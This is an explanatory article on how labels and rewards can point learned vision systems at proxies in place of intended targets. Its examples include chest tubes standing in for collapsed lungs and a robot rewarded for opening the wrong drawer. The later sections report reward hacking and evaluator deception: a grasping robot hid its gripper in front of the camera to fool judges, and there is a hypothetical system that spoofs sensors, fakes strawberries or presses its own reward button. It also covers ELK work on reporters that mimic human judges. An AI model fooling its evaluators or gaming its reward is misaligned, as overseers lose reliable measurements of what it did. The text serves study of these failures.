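# Specifying labels and rewards so that learned vision systems track the intended target

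## Targets, labels, rewards and proxies

A learned vision system is a program that turns images into answers or actions, and it learns to do this from examples rather than from written rules about what a collapsed lung looks like on an X-ray or which motions open a drawer. Designers supply images with the right answers, recordings of a person doing the job, or a score for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its output fits. The weakness of this method is that the examples also share features other than the intended one. If nearly every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest tube, a system that detects tubes will appear, for a while, to detect collapsed lungs.

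### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes in an image and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Training starts with random values for the classifier's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a set of images. Each image has a label, which is the value somebody recorded for it, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no pneumothorax". The classifier makes a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 on that label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The classifier is trained only on the images and their labels, without any information about why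 each image was given its label.

Developers usually split their data at random and keep one part, the test set, out of training. Both parts therefore come from the same distribution, and the data are called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. A good score on an i.i.d. test set shows that the classifier did more than memorise its training images, but it doesn't show which regularity the classifier learned.

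The X-ray case will serve as a running example. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, also called a chest drain (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*). Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. In their test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images contained a drain, which a doctor had inserted after somebody found the problem. Hospitals most need to find the patients without a drain, since an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening and a treated one is usually benign. Researchers still use the pairing of drain and disease as a test bed. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes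 training data in which three quarters of the positive images contain a drain, and test data with equal shares of all four combinations of drain and disease.

### How a robot policy learns

A robot acts through a policy, the learned function that maps its observations to its actions. One of the two main ways to train a policy is imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and training brings the policy's output closer to the recorded actions. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives a simple form of the loss, (â − a)², the squared difference between the predicted action â and the demonstrator's action a. This is how a classifier is trained, but with actions in place of labels. Imitation learning spares designers the work of writing a reward, as *LeRobot* (2026) points out.

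Reinforcement learning needs that reward. The policy makes an attempt (an episode), and a reward function assigns numbers to what happened. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. Here the designers' wishes reach the policy only through r.

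Many recent policies also take instructions in words. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text or scores. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that starts from a VLM and turns camera images and an instruction into actions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), the term VLA came in with RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text tokens. Most VLAs learn by imitation. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them, an approach that Kadam and Parsa say has only recently become practical at scale.

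The second running example comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A robot must open the middle one of several drawers while the upper drawer is already partly open. The policy, which is smaller and more specialised than a VLA, learns first from supervised data and then by reinforcement learning. In the main version, its only reward is a single score at the last of its 75 decisions, given by a visual reward model that sees eight camera frames and the instruction. The researchers read the true drawer positions, which the reward model never sees, from the simulator. The task succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further, they record a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performed the instructed action on an object other than the one named. All other failures form a third category.

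### Targets, proxies, shortcuts and conflict cases

The target is the object or condition that the designers want the system to recognise or act on, such as the collapsed lung or the middle drawer. A proxy is anything else that occurs with the target in the training data and that the system could use in its place. The chest tube is a proxy for the collapsed lung. In the drawer task, a drawer sliding open anywhere in view is a proxy for the middle drawer sliding open.

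A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a proxy and works on the training distribution but fails on conflict cases, the images or scenes where the proxy and the target imply different answers. When a tube is the proxy for a collapsed lung in X-rays, the conflict cases are a collapsed lung without a tube and a tube beside a lung that has re-expanded. When the task is to open a middle drawer, an execution that opens the upper drawer instead is a conflict case for the system that scores it.

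Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave "shortcut" its present meaning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing on pictures with a different layout, because it had learned location. Most people would go by shape, so shape is the intended solution, but nothing in the training pictures favours it over location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

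Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on those images but fail on an i.i.d. test set. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set ("out-of-distribution", or o.o.d., data), where the intended solution still works. An i.i.d. test therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, however large the test set is.

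The phenomenon is older than the word, and not confined to machines. Geirhos and colleagues tell of laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was odd, given how poorly rats see colour. The rats were smelling the paint. (The story rests on a personal communication, so it illustrates the idea better than it proves anything.)

A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines the terms more precisely. It divides input features into those that are relevant to the intended task and those that are not. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer is spurious, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. A proxy can therefore be present in the data without being a shortcut in the trained system. For example, a dataset with many images of tubes does not by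 itself prove that a classifier uses them. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Tubes accompany collapsed lungs wherever hospitals treat the condition, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is an accident of sampling. Many papers use "confounder" loosely for all of this, but the word properly means a common cause of two things. The tube is not a confounder in that sense, because the collapsed lung is the reason for the tube.

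Whether a feature is a proxy depends on what the designers want. If a hospital wanted to count patients who had been treated for a pneumothorax, the tube would be relevant evidence and a good classifier would use it. The survey similarly notes that someone who wants to sort birds by habitat should use the background.

### Four places where a proxy can take over

A proxy can replace the target at four points between the designers' intention and the finished system. The remedy depends on where this happens, and one wrong output is rarely enough to tell.

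Labels may record something other than what designers want. Amazon wanted a hiring tool that would pick out strong candidates but, according to Geirhos and colleagues, trained it on past human decisions. Similarly, a hospital might take its "pneumothorax" labels for X-rays from billing records for chest tube insertions. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would detect tubes rather than pneumothorax. Radiologists can check for this fault without a classifier by re-reading a sample of the training images without seeing the labels. If the labels they disagree with are mostly positive for images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and negative for images with pneumothorax but no tube, the labels record the proxy.

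If the re-reading turns up no errors, the fault may lie in the data. The images may fit two rules, one about lungs and one about drains, because so few of them are conflict cases, where the two rules give different answers. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the 2020 paper, says of the stars and moons that location and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer either. The evidence for this fault is correct training labels together with test errors concentrated in the conflict cases. Real data seldom fit two rules equally well. If 80% of the positive images show drains, a rule based only on drains misses the other fifth, so correct labels do count against it. Whether that is enough to steer the network away from the rule depends on the training.

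A policy produces its own executions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. If a reward model wrongly gives a high score to opening the upper drawer, optimisation can turn an occasional scoring mistake into a frequent failure, which is one form of reward hacking. A classifier's errors don't grow this way, because its answers have no influence on which X-rays arrive next. The failed execution's high score is some evidence of a reward problem, but a second training run that differs only in its reward gives better evidence. Luo and colleagues include such runs, with the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward. If wrong-object failures grow under the camera-based reward and stay level under the simulator's, the reward model is the cause. A visual reward model is also a trained vision system, so the original mistake may lie in its own labels or data.

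In goal misgeneralization, a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal once conditions change, even though the training reward would give that behaviour a low score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that keeps following a misleading companion while its reward falls further below zero. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the paper's definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or have any desire. A policy that learned by imitation was not trained on a reward, so the corresponding check is whether the demonstrations showed the intended task.

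Ambiguous data and goal misgeneralization are closely related. Shah and colleagues also start from two functions that both do well in training and differ afterwards, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise traces goal misgeneralization to a specification that leaves several goals open. The two problems differ in what the system does after its mistake. A classifier that has learned to detect tubes only gives a wrong answer, whereas a policy with the wrong goal steers round obstacles, corrects its grip and completes a sequence of actions that would be excellent if the upper drawer were the one to open.

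These faults can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify the objective badly and the system can then also generalise badly. In such a case, a high score on the failed execution doesn't rule out bad generalisation as a further cause. One would have to retrain on a corrected reward and see how much of the failure remains.

### Random label error and plain incompetence

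Some labels are simply mistakes, as when a tired reader misses a faint line or someone clicks the wrong box. These errors are random, in the sense that matters here, if they are equally likely in scans with and without a drain. Random errors make learning harder, but they don't push the classifier towards a different rule, and anyone who re-reads the images will find them scattered. Careless errors can also be non-random without anyone intending it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected label quality to be high for scans with drains in particular. If readers make more mistakes on scans without drains, the labels as a whole will be skewed towards the drain, even though each mistake is innocent.

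Errors from incompetence don't consistently favor a proxy either. When Shah and colleagues flipped their agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They therefore use the term goal misgeneralization only when the system could have done the intended task under the new conditions. For a classifier, the comparable sign of incompetence is an error rate that is about as high when the proxy agrees with the target as when it doesn't. In the drawer task, most clumsy failures should fall into the third category, but the measurements can't guarantee this. For example, if the gripper slips off the middle handle and drags the upper drawer out by 25 mm, the result is recorded as a wrong-object failure. Many executions, with the drawers rearranged between them, might show whether clumsiness or a proxy caused such a failure, but a single execution can't.

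The distinction between clumsiness and a wrong goal matters in practice because fixing clumsiness can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures which normally improve generalisation may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. For example, a steadier grip helps the robot that was correctly reaching for the middle drawer, but it also makes the robot that was reaching for the upper drawer open the wrong one more reliably.

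## What a label points to

A classifier for collapsed lungs learns from X-rays and the labels people recorded after looking at them, not from the lungs themselves. Several events occur between a lung's collapse and the recording of its label, and the classifier could learn to detect any of them.

The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, works through this difficulty with a strawberry. He imagines a future AI system whose task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another, the annotator, presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. After training, the system can put objects of its own in the room. Each button press ends a chain of causes:

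strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → annotator sees it → annotator judges that it is a strawberry → button pressed

The designers mean "strawberry on the pedestal", but "object that makes the annotator think of a strawberry" and "anything that gets the button pressed" would also separate the positive scenes from the negative ones. A system that had learned the annotator concept could make a convincing plastic strawberry, and one that had learned the button concept could build a small robot to press the button. A concept from the early end of the chain, "object from a strawberry farm", would also be wrong because it would leave out wild strawberries.

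### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky goes further than saying that the labels are ambiguous. He argues that they favour the wrong answer. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs three:

1. The last link of the chain produces the labels.
2. A concept nearer that link accounts for everything that an earlier concept accounts for, and for the annotator's mistakes too.
3. Training selects whatever predicts the labels most accurately.

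A learner that can represent the whole chain will therefore form a concept closer to the button than to the strawberry.

Information theory gives the second premise an exact form. Let S be whether a strawberry is on the pedestal, J the annotator's judgement and B the label. If S affects B only through J, then

I(S; B) ≤ I(J; B),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. (This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result.) The strawberry can't carry more information about the label than the judgement does. If the annotator is always right, the two sides are equal.

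Suppose there are 1,000 labelled scenes: 400 with strawberries, 570 with other things, and 30 with plastic fakes that the annotator marked positive. "Strawberry" then fits 970 of the labels, and "looks like a strawberry to the annotator" fits all of them. A learner using the strawberry concept can do no better on the 600 scenes without a strawberry than to give each a 5% chance of a positive label, for an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.2. With the annotator concept, the loss on those scenes can fall to nearly zero, so training favors that concept.

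### Random mistakes, limited learners and simple concepts

The example depends on the annotator making the same kind of mistake each time. If the 30 wrong labels were instead slips of the finger, spread over scenes of every kind, "strawberry" would still fit 97% of the labels, but "looks like a strawberry to the annotator" would also fit only 97%, because the annotator judged those scenes correctly and pressed the wrong button.

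Whether a mistake is random depends on what the learner can observe. In Yudkowsky's example, the annotator slips on a banana peel and marks a scarf as a strawberry. A classifier that sees only the pedestal can't predict the error, but one that also sees the control-room floor can learn that positive labels are more likely when a peel is there.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if training feedback contains "learnable" mistakes, meaning that a system can learn how they arise, then every "robustly capable" system becomes an evaluation simulator, which answers with the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. A robustly capable system acts optimally, by the training objective, under every possible change of conditions. No real classifier does that, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

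Developers often treat human error as random because random error is easy to handle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted a reward to people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random. The predicted probability of either choice therefore stays between 5% and 95%, and an occasional slip has little effect on the reward. The assumption doesn't help when people keep choosing the wrong clip for the same visible reason, because the fitted reward can reproduce that pattern.

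A learner that can't represent the annotator can't acquire a concept about the annotator. Yudkowsky accepts this, and worries about a system that models only strawberries during development and learns to model people later. But a weaker learner may still fail to learn the target. If the plastic fakes fooled the annotator by their colour and shape, then "red object of this shape" fits all 1,000 labels without representing the annotator at all. This seems the more realistic version of the argument for an ordinary image classifier, because the annotator's mistakes depend on how things look, which is also what the classifier learns from.

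Training may also favour simple concepts over accurate ones. The two can be compared roughly by counting the bits needed to write down a concept together with a list of the scenes it gets wrong. Picking out 30 scenes from 1,000 takes about 190 bits. The annotator concept needs no such list, but a full model of human perception would surely take far more than 190 bits, so "strawberry" has the shorter total description. With a million scenes and the same error rate, the list grows to about 194,000 bits, which reduces the simpler concept's advantage. Neural networks don't literally count bits, so these figures suggest only the direction of any effect, not its size. A preference for simplicity could also favour a concept the designers didn't intend, since "red object of this shape" may well be simpler than "strawberry".

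The argument is therefore strong when mistakes are systematic, the learner can predict them and there is a lot of data. It does not apply when the labels are error-free, and two rules then fit equally well, as in the stars and moons example.

### Goals about pixels and goals about their causes

The pixels that reach the learner are also the end of a causal chain. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in an earlier note, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, that a system with a webcam receives only a pattern of pixels. The teacher means that a strawberry is one of the causes of the pattern, but the system might learn that the goal is the pattern itself. It would then have a sensory goal, which it could satisfy by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam, whereas a causal goal would require it to get a real strawberry.

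The strawberry thus starts two causal chains, one through light and the webcam to the pixels, and the other through the annotator to the button. An annotator in the room can see that the system is holding up a picture and label the scene negative, which adds a conflict case to the training data. A plastic strawberry that fools the annotator gets a positive label, so more labelling by the same person doesn't expose the error. If the annotator also watches through the webcam, a single picture fools both the annotator and the system.

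The distinction between sensory and causal goals may have no practical consequence for a classifier that only sorts the images it receives, but it matters once the system can change what the camera sees, as a robot can. Yudkowsky suggests building an algorithm that models the causes in its environment, can learn concepts about either its sensor readings or their causes, and can spoof its own sensors or make fake objects. The test is to show that it still pursues the real object. He calls even this toy version of the problem "still pretty difficult".

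### Why the learner can't settle the question by experiment

A system that was unsure which concept the designers meant might run experiments. It could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal. If the annotator presses the button, the result favours "looks like a strawberry". The system could then press the button itself while the annotator sees nothing like a strawberry. It would register another positive label, which favours "whatever presses the button".

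Yudkowsky argues that no such experiment can provide evidence against the button concept, because its only result is a button press or the absence of one. Adding another person who can cancel false labels only adds another step, since a capable enough system could deceive or bypass that person too.

Further evidence can still help. If the annotator bites the fruit, they will discover that the plastic one is fake, which rules out the concept "looks like a strawberry from across the room". The remaining concept, "passes for a strawberry when somebody bites it", is much harder to satisfy with a fake. Closer inspection narrows the gap between the annotator's judgement and the target, which is one reason the choice of what to record matters so much in practice.

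### Conservatism, questions and barred concepts

Yudkowsky discusses three possible remedies. One is conservatism, which means the system should reach its goal in ways as similar as possible to the positive examples. If the person always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the system would go to that supermarket for the same brand. This excludes the button-pressing robot, which never occurred in training. It doesn't exclude the plastic fakes in the example above, because 30 of the 430 positive scenes contain one. Conservatism depends on clean positive examples, and it also rules out solutions the designers would have welcomed, such as a strawberry from the garden.

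Alternatively, before acting, the system could describe both candidate concepts, or a hypothetical case in enough detail to tell them apart, and ask the designers to choose. This avoids the trouble with experiments, because the answer concerns the concept and not whether a particular fake passes. But the system must already have both concepts and be able to express them in a way people understand, which a classifier that outputs one probability per image can't do.

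The last proposal is to bar concepts too far down the chain, so that the learned relation between the pedestal and the label may not pass through the annotator's mind or the button. Yudkowsky doubts this would work, because the most accurate predictor still runs through the annotator. The system might learn that predictor in another form, as a very complicated set of properties of the fruit that amounts to a model of what fools people. He nevertheless thinks the problem "doesn't seem impossible". A learning algorithm might, for example, gather everything about the annotator into one part of its model, or stop the strawberry concept from growing more complex once it works well. The essay reports no experiments with these suggestions.

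### The gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), published the year after Yudkowsky's essay, describes a failure much like the plastic strawberry. OpenAI tested the training method mentioned above, which fits a reward to people's choices between video clips, on simulated robots and Atari games. One robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects, but it instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it.

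OpenAI then added thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth and required no new learning algorithm. OpenAI says this addressed "this particular problem", but gives no success rates from before or after the change. For comparison, the same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. A backflip is hard to specify in a formula but easy to recognise on video, so what the judges saw was a good guide to what the robot had done.

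The grasping case supports the first premise of the pointing argument, because the training signal depended on what the judges saw rather than where the gripper was. It is weaker evidence that capable learners come to favour later links, because the robot could have learned without a model of its judges, by trying out movements and repeating those that scored well.

### The diamond and the camera

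*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a thought experiment to examine whether a system with more knowledge than its judges would reveal when they were being fooled.

An AI system guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the actions whose outcome looks best. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the forecast still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have computed that the swap or tampering would occur. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting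 that information out of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". Developers would train it on simple scenes, where people are certain of the answer. But two different reporters would get every training question right. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer about the room. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only in the conflict cases, where the footage would fool a person, and people can't label those cases.

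Here the labels needn't contain any mistakes. A predictable mistake would favour the human simulator, just as the plastic fakes favour the annotator concept, but without mistakes the two reporters tie. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of them training would produce. They look for a way to break the tie through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails:

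- The builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scenes. An onlooker might miss the trick, so simulating an onlooker no longer works. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible. It fails only on tricks that no human would understand, and a superhuman system could find those.
- The builder penalises complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking and the translator only a conversion. The breaker replies that if the predictor's own model of the world is huge and strange, the conversion may be the more complex of the two.
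- The builder penalises reporters that rely on things the predictor computes late, such as the final footage. This resembles Yudkowsky's bar on concepts far down the chain. The breaker imagines a thief who disables the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal. What the viewer will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is.

A breaker's counterexample only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely. The report uses this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that any existing system is a human simulator.

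The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon offered prizes for better proposals. *ELK prize results* reports 197 submissions, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for $274,000 in total. The winning proposals got past the counterexamples already listed, but ARC responded with new counterexamples. One winning proposal used the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. Once the thief is fast enough to raise it between two frames, the direct translator's answer hardly changes, while the human simulator's flips from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. ARC objected that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

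Friedl and colleagues later formalized the tie as a theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the risk remains even without the translation problem that the ARC report treats as central. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator, and it doesn't cover training methods that favour honest systems for some reason other than their behaviour.

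### Looking inside the system

Researchers can go beyond behaviour by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most such experiments use text, where researchers can set up a known truth and a known error.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the vault as short Python programs. A "robber" may remove a diamond object from a list, and three measurements then check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In some programs the robber takes the diamond but all three measurements are still positive, because a rock of equal hardness remains and altered code fakes the other two results. The task is to tell these fake positives from real ones when reliable measurements are available only for simple programs. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four text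 datasets tested but fell short of the best achievable performance.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best method reached 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's errors got 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts got 0.87. The activations therefore still contained usable information about the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one.

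Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues note that the training examples allowed both outcomes, because when Alice is in the prompt, the correct answer is also what the model will say.

More recent work has tried asking the model directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of a model's responses, and finds that for the best models the single answer gives over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. This tests consistency, so a model that always reported what people believe could also pass. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model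 extrapolating from evaluators who are sometimes wrong to one who is never wrong.

Probes trained on labelled sentences are classifiers too, and they can have the same problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, but *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a probe might pick up other properties that correlate with truth, such as whether people commonly believe the sentence. The probe would then track common belief instead of truth, much as an image classifier can track the annotator's judgement instead of the strawberry.

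## Choosing what to record as the label

A label is a measurement that a person or an instrument makes of a patient or a scene, and it can be good or poor evidence of the target. People who design tests and questionnaires call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same value, and valid if it reflects what they want to measure. Reliability is easier to check because it only requires a second reader. But two radiologists who both write "pneumothorax" whenever they see a chest tube will agree perfectly, even though their labels record the presence of the tube rather than the pneumothorax.

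Validity can be put as a condition. Let T be the target, P a proxy and L the label. The label is valid with respect to that proxy if it depends on T and

Pr(L | T, P) = Pr(L | T).

This means that once we know whether the lung has collapsed, knowing whether there is a tube doesn't help us predict the label. A reader who misses 10% of collapsed lungs, with or without a tube, meets this condition, but one who misses 2% of those with a tube and 30% of those without does not. If four fifths of the patients with collapsed lungs have tubes, the second reader misses only 7.6% overall, so their labels contain fewer mistakes than the first reader's but are less valid.

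People often record whatever is convenient as the label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) mentions an algorithm that allocated health resources using health costs as a yardstick, which may have put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs are easy to look up, but they depend on how much care a patient received as well as how much the patient needed.

### Where the value comes from

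Many labels for X-rays come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) note in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that the positive training cases for CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, came from such software alone. Information can be lost at each step from lung to image to radiologist to report to software.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared the labels in MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", with a radiologist's re-reading. The original labels marked as "abnormal" 92% of the images with fractures, 85% of those with metal hardware and only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. They suspect that radiologists in daily practice leave out findings that don't matter much, in which case the label would record something closer to "abnormal and worth mentioning". A classifier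 trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The labels may not be the only reason for this gap, since degenerative changes are also harder to see.

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) argues that treating clinicians' judgements as the truth limits a system to clinicians' performance. This is a little too strong for random errors, which tend to average out in training, but it holds for mistakes that clinicians share. The article recommends labels such as death or the patient's own report of pain.

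An independent reference is a value that comes from somewhere other than the image the classifier sees, such as a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's subsequent history. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) uses MRI to define the cartilage and meniscus damage that a network infers from ordinary X-rays. In the drawer task, the independent reference is the simulator's reading of the drawer positions. Such references are useful because their errors have no particular reason to depend on what the X-ray or the camera shows.

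Independent references also have problems. Doctors mostly take biopsies from patients they already suspect of having a disease, so a collection with only biopsy labels may contain few ordinary healthy people. A biopsy can confirm that abnormal cells are present, but not that they would ever have harmed the patient. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) warns that a mammography system might find more of the less severe cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, and so lead to more treatment with little benefit. Even perfect biopsy labels would not remove misleading correlations from the images. The same paper describes a skin classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers were correlated with cancerous lesions.

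### Reported pain instead of a radiologist's grade

The main example in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* is a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This may be because their pain has more causes outside the knee, such as stress, or because the scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some damage in the knee.

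The researchers trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score for a knee, on a scale where 100 means no pain, from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients for development and tested the network on 11,320 observations from another 1,295 patients. In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse. The difference was still 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but 6.1 points among patients with the same network prediction. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* says the network "eliminated" the disparity, but more than half of it remained.

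The study doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The network was trained to predict the radiologist's grade and 18 other features of the X-ray as well as the pain score, so the pain score supplemented the radiologist's labels rather than replacing them. The main comparison is between a network and a human grade, not between two networks that differ only in their labels. The choice of training patients also affected the result. When trained without Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

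A pain label can also bring in things that aren't in the joint. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average pain of patients whose X-rays look like the one in front of it. If pain is the sum of a part J from the joint and a part O from everything else, the prediction for an X-ray x is

f(x) = E[J | x] + E[O | x].

If O is unrelated to anything visible in the X-ray, the last term is the same for everyone, and stress or poor sleep only makes the training data noisier. But the network can predict pain that doesn't come from the joint if O is related to something the X-ray shows, such as body weight or the type of machine at a particular clinic.

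The researchers checked for this in several ways. Without any controls, a one-point difference in predicted pain went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. Controlling for race, income and education reduced this to 0.83, and separately controlling for recruitment site, age, sex, body mass, previous injury and several other factors reduced it to 0.77. Some of the prediction therefore overlapped with these factors, but most did not. When the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 14% when training included every site. Knees with worse predicted pain were also more likely to be severely painful at later visits, even after controlling for their initial pain.

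The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used. This matters for treatment because using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for joint replacement from 11% to 22%, and replacing the joint doesn't relieve pain that comes from somewhere else.

### Marking where the finding is

With a whole-image label, a classifier that detects chest tubes gets the right answer on every positive image that has one. If annotators instead outline the collapsed region, the same classifier puts the finding in the wrong place, because the tube and the edge of the lung are in different places. Each outlined image with a tube is therefore something like a conflict case at the level of pixels.

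Rueckel and colleagues tested several algorithms on 3,062 chest X-rays of patients lying down, all from one hospital. Of the 677 patients' images with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% showed a tube, compared with 13% of the 2,302 images without pneumothorax. Two of the algorithms share a similar design, in which one part of the network estimates the outline of the detached pleura (the membrane around the lung) and another computes the probability of a pneumothorax. They differ in their training data:

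| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Positive images | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Positive images with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| Origin of the images | One public collection | Public data (42%) and various clinical sites (58%) |
| AUROC, all one-sided cases | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, cases with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC, cases without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

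The difference between cases with and without a tube shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The hardest comparison was between collapsed lungs without a tube and images with a tube but no collapse. Algorithm 1 could not tell these apart, while Algorithm 2 did significantly better, at least for collapses of more than 1 cm.

The outlines don't fully explain Algorithm 2's better results. Algorithm 2 also had images from more hospitals, including about 3% from the test hospital, and its developers had removed positive cases labeled only by report-reading software. Algorithm 1 still depended heavily on tubes, although almost half its positive images had outlines. Its overall AUROC was also lower than the 0.778 of an algorithm that had no outlines. A fairer test would be to train one network twice on the same images, once with the outlines and once without.

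Rueckel and colleagues argue that outlines should also work against proxies nobody has thought of, since the annotator marks the disease and needn't know what else is in the picture. But outlining takes a lot of skilled work and may leave some patients out of the data. Annotators could not outline the smallest collapses, so the training set did not include them, and Algorithm 2 still depended on tubes for collapses under 1 cm.

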